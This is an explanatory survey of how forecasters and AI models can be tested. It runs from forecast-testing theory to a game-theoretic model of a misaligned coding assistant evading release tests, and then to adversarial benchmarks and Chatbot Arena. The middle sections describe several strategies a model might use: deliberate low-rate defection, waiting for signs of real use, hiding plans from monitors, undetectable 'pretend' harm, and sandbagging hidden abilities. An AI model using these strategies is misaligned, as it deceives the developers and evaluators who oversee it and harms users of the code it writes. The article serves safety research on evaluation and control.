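Alice can keep her deadline if she assumes something about the weather. Pomatto calls the set of processes she considers possible a *paradigm*. She rejects any theory outside it and promises to accept the true theory only if it lies inside. A paradigm is *testable* if, for every ε > 0, there is a test with a preannounced sample size for each theory that meets two conditions. The test must pass a true expert with probability at least 1 − ε. For every strategy an ignorant forecaster could use, the paradigm must also contain a process under which he passes with probability at most ε.

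Pomatto's condition for testability uses the total variation distance between two processes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The distance is 1 if some event is certain under one process and impossible under the other. A paradigm is testable exactly when, for every ε > 0, Alice can form a weighted average of its processes, or of limits of them, that is at least 1 − ε away from every process in the paradigm. She then uses this average as the benchmark in a likelihood test.

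The condition holds if each day's weather is decided by an independent toss of a coin with a fixed but unknown chance of rain. Suppose Alice gives equal weight to every chance between 0% and 100%. If the coin has a 30% chance of rain, the long-run share of rainy days is 30% with probability one. Under the average of all the coins, the share is exactly 30% with probability zero, because 30% is only one of infinitely many equally weighted values. The distance between this coin and the average is therefore 1, and the same is true for every other coin.

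The resulting test is simple. Under the average, every number of rainy days from 0 to n is equally likely, so each has probability 1/(n + 1). Bob passes if his coin gave the observed number a higher probability than that. For a forecaster who announces a fair coin, this works out as follows:

| Days | Rainy days needed to pass | Chance that a true expert fails | Most that any ignorant strategy can guarantee |
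|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 7 | 11% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 460 to 540 | 1% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 498,173 to 501,827 | 0.03% | 0.4% |

The last column holds for any strategy, because no coin covers more of the equally likely totals than a fair coin does, and randomising among coins can't improve on the best one. Both errors shrink as the data grow, which the impossibility theorems rule out when Alice assumes nothing. Bob can no longer beat the benchmark by ruling out one history, because the resulting theory isn't a coin with a fixed chance of rain. Pomatto shows that, for tests with one fixed deadline, Alice can ask for daily forecasts instead of a complete theory and lose nothing essential.

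Restricting the test to a paradigm creates a new kind of false rejection. In the previous section's ten-day example, each day's weather repeated the next day with probability 80%. An expert who knows this fails Alice's coin test before the first day, however long his record of success. Alice can admit him by widening the paradigm to all Markov processes, in which tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, and Pomatto proves that this paradigm is also testable. But the wider test could still reject an expert who knows that tomorrow's weather also depends on last week's.

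Alice can't keep widening the paradigm for ever. Sandroni and Shmaya study *exchangeable* processes, in which the probability of a history depends on how many rainy days it contains and not on their order. Every such process amounts to picking a coin at random and tossing it for ever. If the paradigm contains all these processes, it includes the equal-weight average that Alice uses as her benchmark, so Bob can announce that average as his theory. With any finite amount of data, he can manipulate every test that accepts the truth.

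With infinite data, Bob can't. The long-run share of rainy days reveals exactly which coin Nature picked, and his daily forecasts reveal the odds he gave to each coin, so Alice can treat the coin's bias as a single data point and apply a version of the global category test to it. A long finite record isn't enough, even though Alice could learn the bias from it to as many decimal places as she liked.

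Pomatto also describes paradigms that are as wide as possible. Alice picks one process as a benchmark and admits every process at a distance of more than 1 − ε from it. She can test this paradigm with error probabilities of at most ε, but she could not test it if she admitted any other process. If the benchmark is a fair coin, the paradigm admits the expert from the previous section who knew that the chance of rain was 51% and did badly over ten days, but it still excludes an expert who knows that the coin is fair. Separating the 51% theory from the benchmark with a 1% chance of error either way takes about 54,000 days, or nearly 150 years.

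More knowledge doesn't always help Alice. If she knows that the chance of rain is either 40% or 60%, Bob can pick one at random and be right half the time. She also can't test a paradigm made up of a trusted model and the processes within a fixed statistical divergence of it, which is how some economists represent doubts about their models. Any average of those processes stays close to the trusted model, so Bob can announce that model.

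### Hard computation

The impossibility theorems prove that a winning strategy exists, but Bob may not be able to carry it out. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra explored this idea in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009) and, according to Olszewski and Sandroni, found a test that uses only daily forecasts and takes a lot of computation to manipulate.

This doesn't contradict Shmaya's theorem, which places no limit on the forecaster's computing power. The protection depends on the particular test, since researchers have found explicit procedures for passing calibration. It also depends on an assumption about Bob's resources, so a test that defeats one strategic forecaster might not defeat another with more computing power.

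### Comparing experts

If Alice dismisses her only forecaster, she still has to decide whether to take an umbrella. *On comparison of expert* (2017) argues that she would probably fall back on an untested model, perhaps her own intuition. Comparing two forecasters may therefore be more useful than testing one alone.

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) compares two experts by likelihood. If the weather so far had probability f under the first expert's forecasts and g under the second's, the first expert's rank is f/(f + g). In the paper's example, a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, while the first expert always forecasts a 60% chance of rain and the second always forecasts 10%. Both are wrong, but the first is much closer to the true 50%, and after ten days with five rainy ones, the first expert's rank is already above 0.99.

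They prove that this is essentially the only ranking that satisfies three conditions. It must not depend on the experts' identities, be unlikely to put the wrong expert ahead if one of them has the correct model, and give each expert some chance of coming out ahead on events that he considers relatively more likely than his rival does. If they set aside the days on which the two forecasts are similar, the ranking is correct with high probability within a fixed time, whatever the weather process.

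A forecaster who would pass alone can also fail when tested alongside a rival. In the cross-calibration test of Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, Alice groups days by the combination of forecasts that the forecasters gave. The coarse forecasts in the previous section's table passed calibration because it rained on three of the five days with a 60% forecast. The truthful forecast was 80% on four of those days, three of which had rain, and 20% on the fifth, which was dry. Five days are too few to show much, but over a long record the "60%" days would split into a group with rain 80% of the time and a group with rain 20% of the time. In each group, only the truthful forecaster would pass.

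This depends on the comparison including a truthful forecaster. A likelihood test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein relies on the same assumption. If one of two experts knows the truth, either the test identifies him or the other expert's forecasts are close to his. But *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) describes a result of Olszewski and Sandroni showing that two ignorant experts can both pass a comparative test, even with infinite data and without coordinating.

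Barreras and Riascos need only a weaker assumption, that each expert thinks the other might know the truth. They use the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. Alice pays each expert the difference between his score and his rival's, plus a small bonus. An expert who knows the true probability expects to score at least as well as his rival, so he expects to gain at least the bonus. An ignorant forecaster might think that the chance of rain is either 20% or 80%, in which case his safest forecast is 50%. Against a rival who knows the truth, he expects to lose 0.18 on the comparison, or 0.08 after a bonus of 0.1, so he declines if he is sufficiently pessimistic.

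The contract works even if the experts forecast only a single day's weather. It fails if two ignorant experts agree to give identical forecasts, because the difference between their scores is then zero and both collect the bonus.

### What carries over to AI models

None of these papers is about AI models, so the comparison that follows is inference.

A language model with frozen weights is more like an announced theory than a person who forecasts from day to day. The weights and the sampling method fix the probability of every reply to every possible input, including conversations that no user will start. A tester can rewind a conversation, change one line and see what the model would have done, much as Alice can look up forecasts for weather that never happened. This commitment no longer holds if the developer updates the model between tests, or if the model keeps notes that the tester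 can't see or reset.

A complete theory is less useful if nobody can work out what it predicts. Alice finds the end of an interval from what Bob's theory predicts about the whole future. But a tester can try only finitely many inputs on a model, and current methods can't reliably determine from its weights what it would do on the rest.

An endless supply of tests provides the open horizon, but the decision to release a model is made on a particular date. Testers who continue after release are in Alice's position. They can find a reason to withdraw the model at any time, but they can never conclude that it has passed for good.

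Many AI tests avoid the impossibility theorems because the tester doesn't have to accept every possible truth. For example, a program can check whether repaired code works. Such a check resembles restricting the paradigm and has a similar drawback, since it can reject a correct solution that the check's author didn't foresee. Testers can also easily compare models, although the highest-ranked model may only be the least bad.

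The analogy is weakest for the tests that matter most for safety. Rain doesn't depend on Bob's forecast or on whether Alice is testing him. The same is true of inflation or elections that a model forecasts but can't influence, so the theorems apply directly to those forecasts. But when testers want to know whether a model deceives its users, the outcomes they record are the model's own conduct, as if Bob controlled the weather. He could announce any theory and make the weather match it for as long as he thought Alice was watching. Even the global category test would then give Alice no grounds to reject him, and she would learn nothing about what the weather would do after she left.

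## A game-theoretic model of testing an AI that wants to pass

A model that controls its own test results may behave in whatever way gets it released. Kovařík and colleagues analyse this as a game between a company and its coding assistant.

On each task, the assistant can *comply* by writing secure code or *defect* by writing code with a security hole. An aligned assistant aims to comply. A misaligned one gains 1 for each defection in real use, less than 1 for each real task on which it complies, and nothing if the company doesn't release it. The company considers the two types equally likely. It runs 1,000 tests and, if it sees no defection, releases the assistant for 10,000 real tasks.

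Kovařík and colleagues compare a model that unintentionally games tests to weeds that have evolved to look like crops, so that farmers leave them in the field. Training that penalises only the misbehaviour it detects could similarly produce a model that behaves as if it were trying to pass.

The simplest version of the game, described in the first section, gives a misaligned assistant a fixed 1% chance of defecting on each task. It would pass all 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 tries, and if it did pass, it would defect about 100 times in real use. But a strategic assistant would defect more or less often depending on how many tests it faced, so in the other versions it uses whatever strategy benefits it most.

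### If the model can tell tests from use

An assistant that always knows whether a task is a test will comply on all 1,000 tests and defect on all 10,000 real tasks. Its test record doesn't predict its later behaviour, however many tests are added. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment with evolving computer programs. Its designers wanted to avoid fast replication but checked for it only in certain episodes, and the programs evolved to replicate fast in all the others.

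Tests can still establish a minimum level of skill, because solving a hard problem shows that a model is able to solve it, whereas a failure may be deliberate.

### If tests and use look the same

Suppose instead that the tests look exactly like real tasks and the assistant remembers nothing from one task to the next. In game theory, a player has *imperfect recall* if it loses information it once had. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, *absentmindedness*, in which the player can't tell whether it has been in the same situation before. This would be hard to impose on a person, but a company can do this to a model by running many copies in parallel or resetting one copy after every test. This part of the game is based on the model of testing in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024).

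An assistant that could count its tests would comply 1,000 times and then defect. An assistant without memory can only choose one probability of defecting, p, and apply it to every task. It fails the first test if p is 1, and it passes but never defects if p is 0, so its best choice of p is somewhere in between.

Suppose first that the AI gains nothing from complying in real use. It passes N tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ and then gains p per real task on average, so it maximises (1 − p)ᴺ × p. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = Np, or p = 1/(N + 1). The number of real tasks doesn't affect the best p, because it multiplies the gain from every strategy by the same amount.

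With 1,000 tests, the assistant defects on one task in 1,001. It passes about 37% of the time, and if it passes, it defects about ten times in 10,000 real tasks. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that tests a model can't distinguish from real use have a substantial chance of catching a misaligned model and limit the harm it does if it gets through.

A clean record should still reassure the company much less than in the simplest version of the model. In the present version, 1,000 passes only reduce the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%.

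More tests reduce the harm, but they hardly improve the company's chance of catching the assistant:

| Tests | Best defection rate | Chance of passing | Defections in 10,000 real tasks, if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 39% | 909 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 37% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 37% | 1 |

As the number of tests grows, the assistant defects less often, so the expected number of defections during testing barely changes. The harm after release depends on the ratio of real tasks to tests. If the company ran 1,000 tests and then gave the assistant ten million real tasks, it should expect about 10,000 defections. Keeping the expected number near one would take about as many tests as real tasks, which is feasible only with a test generator.

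Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding that a large enough test set would make the harm from a real AI system arbitrarily small. They describe their game-theoretic models as basic illustrations, and this result assumes that the assistant is never sure it is in real use and that the company recognises every harmful act.

The result also depends on the assistant sticking to the plan that looked best before testing began. A player with imperfect recall may change its plan when it receives a task, because it must then judge how likely the task is to be real. Some standard ways of forming beliefs and weighing choices prevent this, and Chen and colleagues assume that the assistant uses one of them.

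It is also unclear how a model would keep to a low, carefully chosen defection rate without being detected. If it worked out the plan in its visible reasoning, a monitor could notice. The 2026 blog post *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* suggests that a model might store the plan in external memory, or let events in the world determine when it misbehaves. The post describes none of these routes as particularly likely but says it would be unwise to assume that all of them would fail. In its example, a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 interactions has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but would misbehave hundreds of times a day if it handled millions of interactions daily.

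### What release is worth to the model

The best defection rate changes if complying in real use has some value to the model. If that value is u, compared with 1 for defecting, the rate becomes 1 − N/((N + 1)(1 − u)), or zero where the formula gives a negative number. For 1,000 tests, this gives:

| Value of complying (u) | Best defection rate | Chance of passing | Defections in 10,000 real tasks, if released |
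|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Once complying is worth at least 1/(N + 1) as much to the model as defecting, the model complies on every task. The company then doesn't detect the misalignment, but the model does no harm as long as it can't tell tests from real use. If complying leaves the model worse off, it has less reason to avoid defecting, so the company usually catches it in testing.

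Chen and colleagues call these two benefits *disciplining* and *screening*. They focus on the case where the model would rather not be released than be released and comply. If it gains 99 from defecting and loses 1 from complying, it won't comply more than 99% of the time, because it would then lose more from release than it gained. It therefore defects at least 1% of the time, and enough tests will almost certainly catch it.

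Disciplining depends on the company's willingness to reject a model that fails. With 1,000 tests, this model would defect only about 1.1% of the time, so a company might profit from releasing it even after it fails a test. If the model's strategy accounts for that, the threat of rejection no longer deters it from defecting. Chen and colleagues prove that a company that can't commit to its release rule does no better than if it could identify misaligned models and reject them all. With enough tests, the company can still screen them out, or come as close to that as it likes.

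The company could also keep the model uncertain without wiping its memory, by drawing the number of tests at random from 0 to 1,000 and not revealing the result. A model that dislikes complying would then do best to defect on its first task, which is a test with probability 1,000/1,001.

Here the company's commitment matters even more, because it must release an untested model if it draws zero. Suppose it can ignore the draw. After the longest possible run of tests, only real use can follow, so a model with a memory defects. A company with strong suspicions won't release it at that point, so the previous stage becomes the last possible point of release, and the same reasoning applies there. Chen and colleagues prove that the tests are then useless, and the company might as well decide on its initial suspicions alone.

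### Waiting for a sign of real use

Perfectly realistic tests are unlikely, so Kovařík and colleagues also consider a model that sometimes sees a conclusive sign of whether it is in a test or in real use. It complies when it sees a sign of a test and defects when it sees a sign of real use. When it sees no sign, its best choice depends on which kind of sign it expects.

Chen and colleagues derive a formula for this case. If complying is worth nothing to the model, it gives the following results for 10,000 real tasks:

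| What the model recognises | Chance of passing | Defections after 1,000 tests | Defections after 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 10 | 1 |
| 90% of tests, no real tasks | 37% | 100 | 10 |
| 99.9% of tests, no real tasks | 37% | 9,990 | 1,000 |
| 1% of real tasks, no tests | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Everything | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A model that recognises 90% of tests defects more freely on the rest of its tasks, because a task with no sign of being a test is more likely to be real. 1,000 tests are then about as useful to the company as 100 tests that the model can't recognise, so the company can compensate by running ten times as many. Even a model that recognises 99.9% of tests has a 63% chance of being caught over 1,000 tests.

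Signs of real use have a different effect, because they let the model wait until it is safe to defect. Suppose 1% of real tasks carry such a sign and no test does. The model can comply on everything else, pass with certainty and defect on about 100 marked tasks after release. If it defects on an unmarked task, it might be rejected and lose all of those opportunities. With N tests, waiting becomes the best strategy once more than 1 in N + 1 real tasks carry a sign. Adding tests therefore makes waiting more attractive, and has no further effect once the model is waiting.

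Waiting is less attractive if the model loses something by complying. A model that gains 9 from defecting and loses 1 by complying will wait only if signs appear in more than 10% of real tasks. If they are rarer, the model has to risk defecting on unmarked tasks, and enough tests will almost certainly catch it.

A sure sign can be as ordinary as the date. Kovařík and colleagues cite a firmware update that made HP printers refuse other companies' ink cartridges, which they had previously accepted. HP had programmed the refusal to begin several months after the update, so a test on the day of the update would not have detected it.

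*deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that researchers should worry more about models recognising real use than recognising tests. A model that misbehaves unless it notices a test gets caught by the first test it overlooks, whereas one that behaves well unless it is sure the situation is real can pass every test without identifying any of them. The post also reports that by May 2026, Claude, GPT and Gemini could describe part of this strategy. When asked how they would act if they were misaligned, they volunteered that they should be careful even when they saw no signs of a test.

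Testers can respond by including the signal in their tests, as the road tests of Volkswagen's diesels did. Chen and colleagues prove that if every signal has at least a fixed minimum chance of appearing in a test, enough tests will almost certainly catch a model whose payoff falls when it complies. Such a model has to defect after some signal, and that signal will keep appearing in tests.

The number of tests needed can be very large. Suppose a sign appears in 1% of real tasks and in one test in 10,000, and complying is worth nothing to the model. With 1,000 tests, the model's best strategy is to defect whenever it sees the sign. It has a 90% chance of passing, and if it passes, it defects about 100 times. With 100,000 tests, the sign should appear in about ten of them, so the model's best strategy is to defect on only a tenth of the tasks with the sign. Its chance of passing drops to 37%,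 and if it passes, it defects about ten times. A generator is therefore valuable against rare signs only if it sometimes produces them.

Some signs are very hard to fake. The post's example is a model that writes a message to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and checks that the message appears there. To rule out all such signs, testers would have to build a matching test for every situation the model meets in use or restrict what the model can see. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, a developer can make a model's behaviour depend on a secret input that no tester with realistic computing power can find by querying the model.

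One commenter on the post objected that even "real use" may be the wrong category. A model might know that an earlier model runs at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and infer that a copy of itself will too. If its aims were easiest to pursue there, it could behave well everywhere else, including in ordinary use. Measurements of whether models can recognise deployment would miss this and might give false confidence. A note since added to the post concedes that the important concepts depend on a scheming model's strategy, which researchers shouldn't assume they can guess.

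### Harm that the company cannot see

In the game so far, the company recognises every defection. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, *pretend*, which serves the misaligned model's aims as well as possible without any risk of detection. The model might, for example, leave a security hole too subtle for reviewers to find. Pretending is worth less to the model than open defection. But it is worth more than complying, and the company can't tell the two apart, so the model never complies.

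The earlier formula still applies, with the value of pretending in place of the value of complying. If pretending is worth 1% as much as an open defection, a model facing ten tests still defects openly on about 8% of tasks. With 99 or more tests, it pretends every time. It then always passes, and gains as much from 10,000 real tasks as it would from 100 open defections. More tests, however varied, only replace visible harm with hidden harm. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that an evaluation is only as good as the evaluator's ability to detect harmful outcomes.

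A grader can also wrongly fail an aligned assistant under the company's rule, because such an assistant sometimes writes insecure code by accident.

### Several kinds of task and hidden abilities

A real model does many kinds of work, some of which may be much easier to test than others. Tewolde and colleagues extend the game to several test scenarios and several rounds of use. They point out that a model might always behave well in one scenario because it stands to gain more by misbehaving in another.

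The company's choice of tests matters as much as their number. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 real tasks involve a specialised kind of code that only ten of the 1,000 tests cover, and complying is worth nothing to the model. Its best strategy is to comply on everything else and defect on one in 11 specialised tasks. It passes 39% of the time and then defects on about 91 real tasks, compared with ten if the tests had included specialised tasks in the same proportion as real use. A generator that produces endless ordinary tasks but hardly any specialised ones would leave the same gap.

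Finding the model's best strategy in these larger games is difficult, and no known method is fast in every case. Tewolde and colleagues compared algorithms on 61 decision problems with imperfect recall, including simulated tests of this kind. A commercial optimisation program failed to finish on simulated tests with more than about 100,000 positions. Regret matching, a method best known from poker programs, took about seven minutes on a test with four million. Regret matching guarantees only that no small change would improve the strategy, but it found the best strategy in the reported problems where the researchers knew the answer. Evaluators could use such methods to check a testing plan too complicated to analyse by hand.

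Models may also conceal what they can do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study this in a separate theory based on the premise that a model can imitate a weaker one by failing on purpose but can't imitate a stronger one. In their example, a developer evaluates a model and then decides which actions to permit.

If more capable models are also better aligned, the developer can do as well as if it knew each model's abilities and aims. It can give more freedom to models that demonstrate more skill, because a weaker, less aligned model can't fake that skill. If more capable models are worse aligned, the developer would want to restrict the models that do well, which gives capable models a reason to underperform. Bergemann and colleagues show that evaluation then doesn't help, and the developer can do no better than give every model the same permissions.

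## Tests written by people: Adversarial NLI, Dynabench and Chatbot Arena

Before language models could write good tests for one another, researchers who wanted an open-ended supply had to pay people to write them. The best-known example is *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of reading a short passage and deciding whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

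A writer received a passage and a target answer, and had to write a statement for which that answer was right but which the current model would get wrong. The model immediately gave a probability for each answer. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third settled any disagreement. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which follows from the passage, but the model chose "neither".

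At the end of each round, the researchers set aside some of the verified errors as a test set, trained a stronger model on the rest of the data and began again. They hoped the loop could run indefinitely, but they stopped after three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
| Share of statements that were verified errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
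| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Accuracy of the model in the loop on that round's test | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa after training on all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| The same, trained and tested without the passages | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Guessing would score 33%. The models in rounds 2 and 3 scored above zero because each time a writer tried to fool the model, they faced one picked at random from a group of similar models. Fooling the model became harder after the first round, even though round 3 added news, fiction and other kinds of passage. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell to 6.9% in round 3.

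The final RoBERTa model scored about 91% or more on two older fixed suites of the same task, so the new tests exposed weaknesses that those suites had missed. But the bottom row of the table points to a problem with the tests as well as the model. In rounds 2 and 3, seeing the passage raised the score by less than three percentage points, and a model that never saw it still beat chance, evidently because the writers had left clues in their wording.

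### Dynabench and the 20-round experiment

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the procedure into a public web platform. It began with four tasks: language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. They planned for tests and models to improve together, and to measure a model's quality by how often people could fool it. For each task, between 33% and 44% of the examples collected were verified model errors.

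The platform's creators acknowledged that this was expensive. An Adversarial NLI item cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for items in the two older suites. They expected the cost to rise as models improved and more attempts to fool them failed, but they hoped the tests would stay useful for longer. GLUE, a fixed suite of language tasks, had lasted less than a year before models reached its ceiling.

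Three or four rounds were too few to show whether the loop would keep improving models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds, which was feasible because they used only ten passages. One group of writers worked without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. The researchers trained copies of the same model on each group's verified statements and tested them on nearly 1,000 new statements, which they and other specialists had written without a model.

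For the first four rounds, the first group's statements, written without a model, produced the most accurate system. After 20 rounds, the system trained on the third group's statements led, with 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the first group's. Its best accuracy was 84.4%, against 93.2% for people. The third group's statements cost about twice as much each, but fewer were needed for the same accuracy. They also helped a different model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with them and 83.1% with the first group's statements, so they did more than exploit quirks of the model the writers were trying to fool.

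On two other test suites for the same task, however, the three systems did about as well as one another and as the model they had started from. Practice on adversarial tests had made them better at reasoning, but mostly about the ten passages those tests covered.

The approach did not become the standard way to test language models. Researchers have mainly used Adversarial NLI as a fixed test set, the kind of benchmark it was meant to replace. GPT-3 barely beat chance on it in 2020. The format suits tasks where an answer is clearly right or wrong, and Kiela and colleagues said that open-ended writing would need further research. Language models now do much of the adversarial writing, while Chatbot Arena collects new prompts from the public without asking anyone to fool a model.

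### Why progress can stall

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) ask whether such a loop would keep improving models even if everyone involved did their job very well. They assume that writers can find all the cases the current model gets wrong, and that developers can always train a model with an error rate of at most ε on whatever mixture of cases they receive. In each round, the developers train a new model on the original cases mixed with the cases that each earlier model got wrong. The final system takes a majority vote of all the models.

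If ε were zero, no two models would be wrong about the same case, so a majority vote of three models would always be right.

Suppose instead that ε is 1%, the original cases are representative and every part of the mixture has equal weight. The first model is wrong on up to 1% of cases. Those errors make up half of the second model's training mixture, so it can get at most 2% of them wrong without exceeding its 1% allowance. The first two models are therefore both wrong on at most 0.02% of cases. Similar arithmetic shows that the third model shares an error with at least one of the others on at most 0.06% of cases. A majority vote of the three is wrong only if at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most 0.08% of cases. In general, three rounds reduce the error rate from ε to some multiple of ε².

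Further rounds may not improve on this. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, and any weights in the mixture or the vote, the error rate can remain at or above ε²/8. They attribute this to forgetting. With equal weights, each new set of errors dilutes the older ones. In a mixture of 20 equal parts, a model can fail a fifth of the cases in one part and still have an overall error rate of 1%.

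This is a worst-case result, so it shows only that a loop can stall. To see whether stalling is common, the researchers simulated the loop 100 times on a suite of small photographs and 50 times on a language inference suite. They had removed every item that a reference model got wrong, so a perfect score was possible, but the error rate levelled off above zero on both suites. Wallace and colleagues trained a single model on all the data instead of taking a vote, but their validation accuracy was also levelling off, so they stopped after 20 rounds.

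Faults in the answer key make the problem worse. Suppose a share δ of the cases, larger than ε, have random answers. No model can learn these answers, so every model gets many of them wrong and the writers keep submitting them as errors. Shirali and colleagues prove that such cases make up a substantial share of the mixture for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. A test set built from those errors would penalise good models on questions that have no right answer.

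The researchers also propose a hierarchical design, which treats the three-round loop as a single step. After the first loop, writers look for errors in its majority vote instead of in one model. Developers add those errors to the mixture and run another three-round loop, then repeat the process once more. The final system takes a majority vote of the three loops' votes. This reduces the error rate to a multiple of ε³. If ε is 1%, that is roughly another hundredfold improvement, ignoring constants. The researchers prove that the design can't guarantee ε⁴, which is what squaring the error a second time would give.

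This requires nine rounds of collection instead of three. The rounds must run one after another, because separate teams working at the same time might find the same errors. A third layer would take 27 rounds, more than anyone had run when the paper appeared.

### Unfairness to the model in the loop

A model is at a disadvantage on a test whose items were chosen because it failed them. BERT scored 0% in round 1 of Adversarial NLI because the rules admitted only items it had got wrong. In round 2, RoBERTa scored 19.3%, while BERT scored 32.6% after training on the first round's data, even though RoBERTa was the better model on the older suites.

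In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the handicap with 18 models and four fixed suites. They used an automatic filter instead of hiring writers. The filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the items, discards the items that most classifiers get right, and repeats. Filtering with a stronger model made the remaining items harder for nearly every model. On one suite, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

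But the ranking of the models depended on which one served as the filter. A model usually fell several places when tested on items that its own base model had filtered, and none rose. Human labellers had also disagreed on a disproportionate share of the surviving items, much as the theory of noisy answer keys predicts. The evidence from items written by people supports the same conclusion but is more limited, because only two of the models in the study had also been in the loop when people wrote the items.

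Nie and colleagues reply that their writers found weaknesses of a whole class of models, because the writers faced a randomly chosen model from a group at each try and the group still scored below chance. But the models in the group differed only in their random starting points, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of model. Kiela and colleagues suggest having writers test several different architectures, and scoring models on all earlier rounds as well as on good fixed suites. They concede that this can't guarantee fairness to future models. Phang and colleagues agree that a mixed group might reduce the handicap, but point out that it would cost more and leave the disputed items in place.

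The handicap does no harm if the aim is to find faults to repair, but when a company compares models or sets a pass mark, an honest system could fail just because it was the one people were trying to fool when they wrote the questions.

### Endless prompts and anonymous votes

Chatbot Arena avoids this handicap because users don't choose their prompts to defeat a particular model. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one.

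The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that model A beats model B with probability π_A/(π_A + π_B). The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The scores can therefore be used to compare two models that were never paired in a vote.

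*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants of a model and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The researchers identified these variants largely by asking the anonymous models who had made them, a method they acknowledge is imperfect. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

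Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also reports a simulation, but its figures are inconsistent: a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another.

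LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test variants privately and that this policy had been public since March 2024. They also noted that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. By their calculation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary.

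The overlapping margins don't refute the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the best score is exploiting random variation. If identical copies had margins of about 20 points, as in the experiment, the best of 27 would score about 20 points too high on average. But Arena is right that fresh votes correct this, provided the site keeps collecting them for the publicly available version.

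Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of a variant that voters really prefer. The technical note describes finding that variant as part of a benchmark's job. A developer can also learn the voters' taste this way, by trying 27 styles and keeping the one that wins.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to a few private variants at a time. Arena promised a smaller change. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would treat the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

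### Learning what voters like

Each contest on Chatbot Arena also gives the developers a prompt to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%.

Old prompts are useful because many new prompts repeat them. In about 197,000 single-message conversations from late 2024 and early 2025, an average of 20% of prompts each month were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. An unlimited supply of prompts doesn't guarantee variety if people keep asking the same things.

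To measure how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed suite of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o comparing their replies with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

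| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that ArenaHard, a fixed suite graded by a language model, isn't the Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on Arena-style prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how many points the training would have gained on the live site.

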